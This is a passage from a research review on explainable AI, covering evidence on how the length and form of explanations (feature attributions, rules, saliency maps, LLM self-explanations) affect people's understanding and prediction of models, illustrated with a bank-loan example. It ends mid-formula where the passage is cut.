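*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* cites Zemla and colleagues (2017) as evidence that people sometimes prefer complexity. In their first experiment, 235 people in the United States each rated one of 24 answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum. The answers covered history, public health, law and social policy. Answers with more separate causes got better ratings (a correlation of 0.64), and so did longer ones (0.60). Answers that seemed to have gaps got worse ratings (−0.65).

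The answers differed in many other ways, so the second experiment controlled the content. For each of six questions, such as why China's population was growing despite its one-child policy, the researchers prepared two explanations with different causes and a third that combined them. The 90 participants rated the combined version higher than the average of its two parts for all six questions, and 75 of them gave combined versions higher ratings overall. The combined version was rated significantly higher than the better of its two parts for only three questions, but it was never rated worse, even when it included more causes than participants had said a good answer should have.

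But these ratings didn't measure whether anyone understood the answer or whether it was true. One explanation of China's growing population cited a falling death rate, although the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The joined explanations were also connected prose with only a few causes, so their success is weak evidence about how well a table of forty scores would work.

The two sets of results are compatible if the preference for simple explanations depends on the situation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports results from 544 adults. They strongly preferred one cause over two when there were two separate effects to explain, as with Lombrozo's aliens. The preference was modest when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and it reversed with another arrangement of causes. In *Simplicity and Complexity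 Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil propose that people expect simple explanations to be more probable before considering the evidence and complex ones to fit the evidence better, and weigh these two considerations against each other.

In *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) found across three studies that people rated an explanation more highly when it supported the inferences they needed for their task. A developer and an applicant could therefore reasonably rate the same list differently.

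### Overestimated understanding

A good rating can also reflect a mistaken feeling of understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, they rated their understanding of those four lower than before. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

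One reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Trust in a source may add to the problem. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may mistake a source's shallow explanation for a deep one.

A list of forty precise scores could easily make people overestimate how well they understand a decision. An applicant might feel that the list explains everything until they try to say what would happen if they closed two accounts. A confident one-sentence explanation could mislead them in the same way. Rozenblit and Keil did not test attribution lists, so their experiments can't show which format causes more overconfidence, but they do give a strong reason not to compare formats by asking people whether they understand.

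### Limits of working memory

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of experiments and concluded that the limit is about four chunks on average, fewer than the seven George Miller suggested in 1956. A chunk is a set of items that are strongly associated with one another and more weakly with everything else. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are hard to remember as twelve separate items, but someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four chunks to remember. The figure is not settled, as Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that memory is limited by time rather than number.

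An explanation can sometimes have more than four rows. Cowan excludes experiments in which the material stays visible, because people can look back at it, as they can with a printed list. The limit matters more when a reader has to combine rows, for example to work out how three changes would affect one another, because the intermediate results also take up memory.

Grouping would reduce the number of things to keep in mind. The bank could add up its forty scores under four headings, such as debts, income, payment history and details of the loan, and the four totals would still sum to 19. But a total can hide scores that cancel out. If one debt adds 6 points and another subtracts 5, the heading shows only 1 point, and the applicant can't tell that paying off the first debt might make a real difference. Another limit is that grouping helps only readers who already associate the items under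 each heading.

### When selection hides the factor that matters

The most serious objection to short explanations is that whoever writes them can leave out the factor that matters most to the reader. Suppose the applicant's postcode added 4 points to the estimate. The bank could truthfully mention only the card balances and new accounts, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect that their postcode had counted against them. The bank also has an interest in naming things the applicant did rather than things the bank chose. Lewis observed that people who name different causes of the same crash may agree on all the facts, because one is looking for the cause that is easiest to fix and another for the cause that deserves blame.

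One reply is to let the applicant choose the comparison. If they ask why the bank approved a neighbour from a different postcode, a complete contrastive answer has to include the postcode, even if its score is small. The bank then no longer controls the selection, though it still has to report the differences honestly.

A full list can also hide a factor's influence. The postcode might be in the seventeenth row, or its influence might be spread over several correlated features with small scores. Lewis's warning about giving people more than they can handle applies here, since the applicant could have the full list and still miss the postcode's influence.

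Railton's account suggests a compromise. The bank could send a short explanation and keep the forty scores on file to answer further questions, including whether a particular feature played any part. This would restore some of the conversation that short explanations normally depend on. But an applicant who has never suspected the postcode won't ask about it, so an auditor or someone else with the time and knowledge would still have to go through the full list.

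## Experiments that vary how many factors people are shown

Several research teams have tested explanations of different lengths by giving everyone the same task but showing some people more factors, rules or background than others. In the largest set of experiments, people shown a formula with eight features made errors about twice as large when predicting a model's output as people shown one with two. In a much smaller study of a music recommender, the people given the most complete explanations understood the system best. None of the teams gave people a list of forty scores like the bank's.

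### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 online workers in the United States for four experiments on apartment prices. In the first, 1,250 people saw eight facts about each apartment in a New York neighbourhood, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Some also saw predictions from a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw predictions from a model that used all eight facts. About half of the people shown each model's predictions also saw its formula. A fifth group had no model.

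The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature formula kept these three numbers and added six more terms. Both formulas list every term in their model, and the terms add up to the prediction. The researchers chose the ten typical apartments in the test so that both models priced each one the same to the nearest $100,000. For these apartments, the groups therefore differed only in what they saw of the model.

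After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment (a forward simulation test). They then saw the model's prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The table shows the average results for the typical apartments.

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the prediction | Gap between own estimate and prediction | Error in own estimate |
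|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, with formula | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, with formula | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, no formula | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, no formula | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | n/a | n/a | $331,000 |

People shown the eight-feature formula were worse at predicting the model than people shown no formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned that comparison, but the same pattern appeared when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. Anyone who worked through either the two-feature or the eight-feature formula would have come within $50,000 of the rounded prediction, so many people must have been estimating instead of calculating, even with two features.

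The experiment compared complete explanations of two different models, rather than a complete and a shortened explanation of the same model. This matters little here, because the constant and the terms for bathrooms and floor area gave almost the same prediction as the full eight-feature formula. The other six terms added reading but almost no information about the prediction. The bank could not assume the same of its forty scores, because the 38 smallest might together decide whether an applicant is above or below the limit.

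Being able to predict the model's output did not lead to better decisions. Participants with the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, although on average everyone would have done better by adopting its predictions. Having a model reduced the average error by at least $83,000, while the way the researchers presented it changed the error by at most $16,000, about 1% of the average price.

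### Noticing the model's mistakes

The test ended with two unusual apartments that the models overpriced. The first had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but one model priced it at about $1.1 million and the other at about $1.2 million. People without a model priced it more accurately than people with one. The researchers invented the second apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million.

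Participants who could see the formula had a way to spot the problem, because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment. Yet for the three-bathroom apartment, they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than participants who saw only the prediction did. The number of features made no significant difference to this result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd layout, a form of information overload. Their third experiment, with 1,000 people, was consistent with this. Participants priced all the apartments themselves before they saw a model, and afterwards those with the formula were as good at correcting its mistakes as those without it. But another possible explanation is that people in the earlier experiments had guessed the model's prediction just before giving their own estimate.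 Those with the two-feature formula may have guessed its overly high prediction accurately and then stuck to that number.

The fourth experiment was designed to separate the two explanations. Its 800 participants all had the two-feature model and did not have to guess its prediction. Half of them saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people who did not see it said $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. For an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, people who got no warning averaged $1.03 million with the formula and $0.92 million without it. Among people who saw the warning, the averages were $0.89 million and $0.84 million, and the difference between them was not statistically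 significant.

Nobody made earlier guesses in this experiment, so such guesses cannot be the whole explanation. The result is weaker evidence for overload, because the researchers did not measure what people looked at. A visible formula might also make a price seem justified until a warning casts doubt on it. The harmful display contained just two terms and a constant, so the result is a reason for caution about showing people how a model works while they check its output, whether the explanation is short or long.

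### More rules and new concepts

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, varied the number of rules instead of the number of features. Participants read if-then rules that supposedly described an alien's tastes, along with the alien's circumstances and a proposed meal, and checked whether the meal followed from the rules. A parallel version replaced meals with medicines. The researchers used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 600 people online and analysed results from 452, excluding nearly all the others for mistakes on the practice questions.

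Each extra rule added 3.8 seconds to people's response time in the meal version and 3.3 seconds in the medical version. People therefore took about half a minute longer with ten rules than with two. They also rated the explanation about 1.4 points lower on a ten-point scale. Accuracy fell slightly with more rules, but after a correction for the number of tests, the drop was statistically significant only in the medical version.

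A year later, largely the same team added two tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). People also had to choose a meal that would satisfy the alien, and to say whether the verdict on a proposed meal would change if one of the circumstances changed. This time each extra rule added only about one second, and the effect was clearly significant in only one of the two versions. Length had no significant effect on accuracy. The type of question mattered more. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a change than to choose a meal, and they got more of them wrong. A refused applicant who wonders what would happen if they closed two accounts is asking this harder kind of question, regardless of how long the explanation is.

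New concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did. In one explanation, a rule defined "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and later rules used the word. Lage and colleagues found that each new concept added about six seconds. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when concepts were named than when their definitions were written out wherever they applied, although the researchers had expected names to save time. Narayanan and colleagues had earlier found the same, with a difference of 12 to 15 seconds. Repeating a condition in several rules added little time, about two seconds per repetition in Narayanan and colleagues' study and no significant amount in Lage and colleagues' study.

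These results give some reason to doubt that sorting the bank's forty scores under a few headings would help applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that defining a new unit in terms of simpler ones could limit how much a person has to process at once, but in these experiments the new units slowed people down. However, participants had to learn the arbitrary label "windy" on the spot, while most applicants already know what counts as a debt.

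Accuracy may have held up because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. In pilot studies with a time limit, people made many more mistakes. The researchers also analyzed data from only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because so many failed the practice questions. The results therefore apply to people who could already follow the rules, and longer explanations might cause more errors among everyone else.

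Rules also differ from scores in that a reader can look for the one rule that applies and skip the rest, whereas every row of an additive list contributes to the total. An extra row could therefore take more time than an extra rule if the reader needs the total, and less if the reader only wants to look up one factor. Lage and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to models that predict a number.

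### A music recommender that people understood better

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* that more complete explanations helped. Their 17 participants each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and after each song said why they thought the system had chosen it. The system first found people with similar tastes and picked artists they listened to. It then used 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like, based on features such as tempo and loudness.

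The researchers varied how much of the system the explanations covered (completeness) and how accurately they described the parts they covered (soundness). The most complete explanations showed 15 similar listeners instead of 5, gave the system's confidence in each song, and included a diagram of the whole process. The soundest explanations described the actual decision trees, while the least sound described a much simpler model that used one feature.

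Kulesza and colleagues scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from people shown the explanations that were both the most complete and the soundest, and most people in the middle group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and a middle level to work best. People in the two groups shown the most complete explanations averaged 5.5 mentions of features the system used, compared with 4.3 in the other groups, and 4.6 mentions of features it did not use, compared with 6.3.

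Participants with the most complete explanations had more to read, but they rated the benefits of studying them, relative to the effort, more favourably than the other groups did. Truthful detail about only part of the system worked badly. The group that saw the real decision trees but the least complete account of everything else had some of the lowest scores, and one member said she was still trying to make sense of the sheet about the trees.

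The least sound explanations most closely resemble short, selected ones, because they named a single feature for each song. The group that received them gave the three lowest trust scores. One participant could not understand why the explanation repeatedly cited loudness and never mentioned energy. These participants were right to be suspicious, since the single feature came from a simplified model rather than the one that had chosen the song. A short explanation that accurately reflected the real model might have earned more trust.

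Each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusual participants could have produced much of the difference, and the researchers presented the study as qualitative. Participants also received credit for describing how the system chose artists and songs, and only the groups with the most complete explanations had the diagram of that process. Part of those groups' advantage may therefore have come from repeating what the researchers had told them. Being told was still a benefit, because people with less complete explanations seldom worked out the process for themselves.

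Every group in this study received a full list of the song features that the system could use, so completeness did not mean a longer list. Even so, every participant assumed at some point that the system used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman who had read the list several times asked whether the system considered lyrics, then reread the list and concluded that the system probably did not.

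### Fewer factors with more detail about each

Counting rows is a crude measure of how demanding an explanation is, because one row can be much harder to read than another. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to measure the demand more precisely and reduce it without losing much accuracy. They started from two common displays of how a model works overall. One has a bar for each of a few features, which is easy to read but often inaccurate because it assumes that every feature has a linear effect. The other has a curve for each feature, which is more accurate but takes more effort to read.

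Their measure of cognitive load, the mental effort of reading the display, is

load ∝ sections of curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

A curve gains a section each time it changes direction, so one that rises, falls and rises again has three sections. Abdul and colleagues set α and β from the time people took to read and memorise each kind of chart. Their program then smooths some curves, turns others into bars and removes the least informative features. They report that the resulting mixture can lower the load without lowering accuracy, or raise accuracy without raising the load. They ran simulations on four datasets and compared the mixture with the two standard displays in a study of 398 people.

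For the refused applicant, a curve could be more useful than several scores, because it could show the effect of paying off only part of the card balances. The bank could make room for the curve by dropping features that barely affect anyone's risk. But the formula treats a missing feature as requiring no attention from the reader, on the assumption that nobody looks for it, and an applicant who suspects that their postcode mattered would look for it.

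*Incremental XAI* (2024) calls showing fewer features the most common way to reduce the load on readers, but notes that it also limits what an explanation can convey. It criticises methods such as COGAM for treating each explanation separately, although people can build up knowledge from one to the next. Learning a long list in stages might therefore be worthwhile for a loan officer who reads explanations every day, but it would do little for an applicant who receives one letter.

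### Whether the results conflict

The apartment and music experiments added different kinds of information. The six extra terms in the apartment formula had almost no effect on the predictions people were trying to guess. The diagram of the music recommender showed the process people were trying to describe, which they would otherwise have had to infer. Both results make sense if added information helps people when it answers the question they are asked and hinders them when it doesn't. This would also explain why extra rules slowed people down in the alien experiments, where most of the rules didn't apply to the case at hand. But the evidence that added information helps when it answers the question comes from only 17 people.

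The participants also had different amounts of time and reasons to make an effort. The music sessions lasted up to two hours and included questions from a researcher and songs the system had chosen for each person. The apartment experiments paid online workers a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, however well they did. Applicants who want to contest a refusal may be more like the music listeners in this respect, while those who only glance at the letter may be more like the online workers.

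Lage and colleagues cite other mixed results. Two earlier studies found that larger models can sometimes be easier to interpret. In a 2015 study of a system that advised clinicians, Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this but reduced trust. More detail can therefore increase people's trust in a system without helping them judge when it is wrong.

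None of the main experiments compared a full list with a shortened list for the same decision by the same model, and none used more than ten features or rules. To find out which list the bank should use, researchers would need to show some people all forty scores and others only the largest three, then ask everyone what would happen if the applicant closed two accounts and whether the postcode had affected the decision. People with the short list might well do better on the accounts question, but if the postcode's score were the tenth largest, only people with the full list could answer the postcode question.

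## Experiments in which people predict the model's output

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people understand a model by asking them to predict the model's output. In a typical experiment, one group studies examples of the model's outputs with explanations, and another group studies the same examples without them. Both groups then predict the output for new inputs. With the bank's model, both groups might study the cases of twenty past applicants and the model's decisions, but only one group would see the forty scores for each applicant. If the scores help people understand how the model works, the group that saw them should predict better.

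The comparison group matters because people learn a lot from examples alone. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), people predicted how a network would classify leaves. Those who saw no explanations still improved from 70% to 79% correct over three rounds.

People can also predict an accurate classifier's output without knowing anything about the classifier. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will usually predict correctly that the network will output "cat". Researchers therefore often choose test inputs so that the model is wrong on half of them, and a participant who always gives the true answer will score 50%.

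### Explanations that give away the answer

An explanation can raise people's prediction scores by revealing the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, note that LIME reports its own estimate of the model's output, so a participant who has the LIME explanation of a test input hardly needs to think to make a prediction. Colin and colleagues imagine an attribution method that encodes only the model's output, which would let people predict perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

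People quickly notice when they can get the output by adding up the scores. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting the outputs of classifiers that used five features. The scores stayed on the screen and only the output was hidden. All the participants who saw signed scores came to add up the bars for each side. One participant just compared the amount of each colour. They were reading the chart correctly, but the same strategy would work for any model.

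Researchers usually prevent this by explaining only the study examples and removing the explanations before the test. In counterfactual simulation, they can instead explain the original input and ask about a changed version of it. Removing the explanations makes the test harder because people have to remember what they learned. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the examples, and some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. Colin and colleagues kept the latest examples on the screen during the test.

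### Film reviews and income records

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some returned to try a second method, so the researchers collected 39 tests and 2,166 predictions of two neural networks' outputs. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

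In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the model's outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

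The researchers compared five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule that almost guaranteed the output. A third method showed the most similar known case, a fourth showed a series of small changes that would reverse the output, and the fifth combined the other four.

Before seeing explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME improved their accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8, but on reviews by only 1.0. The only other clear improvement came from showing similar cases, which raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. These were two of 20 comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 would look significant by chance even if the explanations had no effect.

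Colin and colleagues object that participants always predicted without explanations before predicting with them, so practice could explain an improvement. But everyone had the same practice, and most of the other methods produced much smaller gains on the income data than LIME did.

Combining four methods gave people the most information, but it improved their accuracy by only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on incomes, and neither gain was statistically significant. Participants still rated the combination among the best explanations when Hase and Bansal asked them to score, from 1 to 7, how well each one showed the reasons for the output. On reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for incomes was almost the same. The study therefore found no evidence that the ratings predicted which explanations helped, although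 it was too small to rule out a modest link.

LIME may have worked better on incomes because every record contains the same features. Someone who learns that education raises the estimate for one person can use that to predict the estimate for the next. A word that mattered in one review may never appear in another.

A list that scores only what is in the input also leaves out words that a change might add. For example, the network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. An altered version replaced three words, including "human" with "devoid", and the network classified it as negative. LIME had given each of the three original words a weight below 0.04, compared with a starting value of 0.91, so someone reading those scores would expect the changes to make little difference. The list could not include "devoid", because the word wasn't in the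 original sentence. After participants saw explanations of various kinds, only 7 of 13 predictions for this sentence were right. An applicant has a similar problem if they want to know how the bank's model would treat a kind of debt they don't yet have.

### Saliency maps for photographs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar examples, half of which the network had got wrong. Some participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but nobody saw one for the photograph itself.

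People with maps were right 60.7% of the time and people without them 55.1%, a difference of less than one photograph in 14. The network had detected the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, including four that did not contain it, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%, higher than either group's score.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. They predicted its output correctly for 79% of the photographs it classified correctly, but for only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of the animals it missed. Even with maps, they did no better than chance on the mistakes. They expected the network to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on only 43% of these photographs.

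The maps did change what people paid attention to. When participants listed what they thought the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features mentioned by those with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for those without. Participants with maps also mentioned the background and colours less often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that a map can't highlight a property of the whole image, such as contrast, and may draw attention away from it.

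In another experiment, maps made people worse at predicting a network's mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that a network had mislabelled. The workers knew the correct label and picked the network's wrong label from five options, the other four of which were random. Some workers also saw five maps of each photograph, made with three methods, including Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad.

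In the first experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without them, but the two conditions used different photographs and many workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. The maps explained the same outputs that workers had to guess, so any information they leaked about those outputs should have helped the workers who saw them.

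Most of the harm came from two kinds of mistake. When the network had confused objects that look alike, maps lowered workers' accuracy from 84% to 66%. When it had relied on the surroundings, as when it labelled a photograph of a bathroom without a curtain "shower curtain", accuracy fell from 59% to 41%. Without maps, workers could do well by choosing the option that best matched the picture, and the maps may have led them to abandon this strategy. Shen and Huang suggest other possible causes, including maps that were inaccurate or too subtle to read. They also acknowledge that showing five maps together may have made each one less useful.

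### Why maps helped on some image tasks

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, recruiting 1,150 online workers and analysing results from about 720 who passed their checks. Each participant did one task with one kind of map, or with none. They studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without maps. They did this three times, with new images each time.

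One group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas but had nothing to do with the network. This tested whether people do better with any map at all, perhaps because it makes them look more carefully. The researchers measured the usefulness of a method as

usefulness = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

and combined the results of the three rounds. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference.

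In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves mostly by the background. In the second, it distinguished two plant families by their leaves, and in the third, red foxes from kit foxes. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no maps.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
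| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With Grad-CAM, people predicted the husky network's output correctly 84% of the time in the last round, compared with 63% without maps. Grad-CAM lacks additive completeness, but it was more useful on this task than integrated gradients, which have it. Its coarse map made it easy to see that the network was using the snow or grass. On the leaf task, the network relied on fine details such as veins and edges, and plain gradients, which also lack additive completeness, were among the most useful maps. Colin and colleagues think that the best method depends on the size of the features the network uses.

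None of the maps helped with the foxes, and Colin and colleagues considered three possible reasons. One was that the maps were unfaithful to the network, but by a removal test they were about as faithful on foxes as on the other two tasks. On those two tasks, some of the least useful methods did best on this test. Removal tests have serious flaws, so this result may reflect the test as much as the maps.

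Another possibility was that the maps were too complex. The researchers estimated each map's complexity from how well it compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful for the huskies, but the maps for the foxes were not especially complex.

The third explanation fitted best. A map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not which features of those parts. If the map highlights snow behind one animal and grass behind another, a viewer can easily see the difference. But if it highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. The researchers measured by computer how similar the highlighted regions in the two classes looked. Maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike, and they looked most alike for the foxes.

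This is a correlation across only three tasks, and the tasks differed in other ways. The researchers chose the foxes because the network often confused them, so the network may not have had a consistent rule that people could learn. Still, their explanation fits the harm that Shen and Huang found for objects that look alike. It also applies to the bank's list. From a score of 5 points for new accounts, the applicant can learn that the accounts mattered, but not whether the model responds to their number, their age or how close together the applicant opened them.

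### Editing a review to change the output

People may need to weigh dozens of factors to predict a model's output but know only a few to change it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested how well people could do both with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People classify these reviews correctly only about 60% of the time, so they have few correct intuitions to rely on. The researchers compared a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, with BERT, a much larger neural network. Both models were right almost 90% of the time.

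The 173 participants first guessed the model's output for a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in that output, without changing what the review said about the stay. For example, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We". The model's output updated as they typed. In training, most groups also saw highlighting that showed the words' scores. Participants saw a test review without highlighting after every two training reviews.

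Some of the BERT groups saw highlighting from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw the word weights of a linear model that was trained to imitate BERT and agreed with it on 88% of reviews. One of these groups also saw a list of 40 cue words, the 20 that pointed most strongly to each answer.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Fall in confidence (test) | Outputs reversed (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
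| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 points | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 8.9 points | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 points | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 points | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 points | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 14.9 points | 21.3% |
| BERT, the same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 23.6 points | 31.6% |

None of the explanations clearly improved people's guesses. This is most surprising for the linear model, because its weights exactly describe how it treats each word. Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few associations without understanding how all the words combine, and that a few associations are enough for editing.

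The editing results support this, at least for the cue words. People who had seen these words during training reversed the output for almost a third of the test reviews, compared with an eighth for people without explanations. For the linear model, seeing the weights gave an advantage of only 3 points of confidence. Arora and colleagues call this statistically significant, but their 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0.

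Integrated gradients helped only while people could see them. In training, people with this highlighting reversed 24% of BERT's outputs and people without it reversed 15%, but there was almost no difference on the test reviews. The training result may be more relevant to an applicant who can keep the bank's letter and refer back to it. Unlike applicants, though, the participants could also see the effect of every edit immediately.

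The explanations failed even though people paid attention to them. About half of the first words people deleted were among the most highlighted fifth, compared with the one fifth expected from random deletion. People with LIME followed the highlighting most closely, but editing the words LIME highlighted had less effect on BERT's output.

The most useful explanation for BERT was therefore a short summary of a rough imitation of the model. It described how BERT generally behaved and gave people words they could insert into any review, while the other methods described one review at a time. The bank could similarly tell applicants which few facts usually matter most. That would help them plan changes, but it might be wrong about the decision they had just received.

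### Explanations from language models

A language model can also write its own explanation, which usually covers only selected factors. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a question and the language model GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related yes-or-no question. For instance, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car.

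Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its first answer raised volunteers' accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the second question, but they could also mislead. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly expected GPT-4 to judge police officers dangerous.

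### Language models as stand-ins for people

Many recent experiments use a language model instead of people to make the predictions. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends counterfactual tests from classification to the generation of longer text, where checking many predictions by hand would take a lot of work. Replacing people saves less on simple tasks. Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one more attribution method on people would cost about $50 per task.

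*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by the same two researchers as the GPT-4 study, tested attributions written out as sentences, using a language model instead of people to make the predictions. Three other models answered questions about short passages, and the predicting model guessed their answers to other questions about the same passages. Naming the sentence that had most influenced an answer improved these predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. Naming the single most influential word made almost no difference, probably because a word means little without its context. Naming three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 14 points to 17.

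The models' step-by-step reasoning improved people's predictions even more, by 18 to 24 points. But the reasoning of one model, Llama, improved predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average, compared with 24 for its own. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from help with the passage rather than information about Llama.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a similar problem when language models stood in for people and predicted the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so always choosing the correct label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, the language models scored more than 70% without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of its mistakes, presumably because the same texts were hard for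 both. Adding explanations, including LIME scores for words, changed few predictions.

Hiding the class names prevents the stand-in from doing the task itself, but it creates a new kind of leakage. If the classes are professions labelled only by number, an explanation that mentions surgery reveals which number means "surgeon". Poché and colleagues tested an explanation that only named the predicted class, and it beat every real method of the same type. They recommend including a leaky explanation like this in every such test, using several stand-ins, and choosing more cases where the model is wrong. Their own stand-ins were fairly small and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently.

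*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well five stand-ins, ranging from a small Gemma model to Claude Opus 4.8, could predict two other models' responses to altered prompts. The two models' ordinary explanations did not help. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weaker stand-ins but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong.

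Results from a stand-in may also not carry over to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained model's success at prediction to approximate how useful explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. But in Hong and Roth's results, explanations improved the weaker stand-in's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 for people. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the stand-ins predicted outputs for more models and questions. On the questions that both answered, the stand-in's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, where random guessing would match 50% of the time.

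With good controls, a stand-in for human participants can show that an explanation contains information that helps with prediction, but not that people would notice the information, remember it or find it among forty rows. Stand-ins are most useful for choosing which explanations to test on people.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues took a different approach and built a stand-in with some human limits. Their program predicts an output by recalling similar examples, and gives each remembered example x′ the weight

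exp(−α × d(x, x′) + A), where A = −λ × ln(t)

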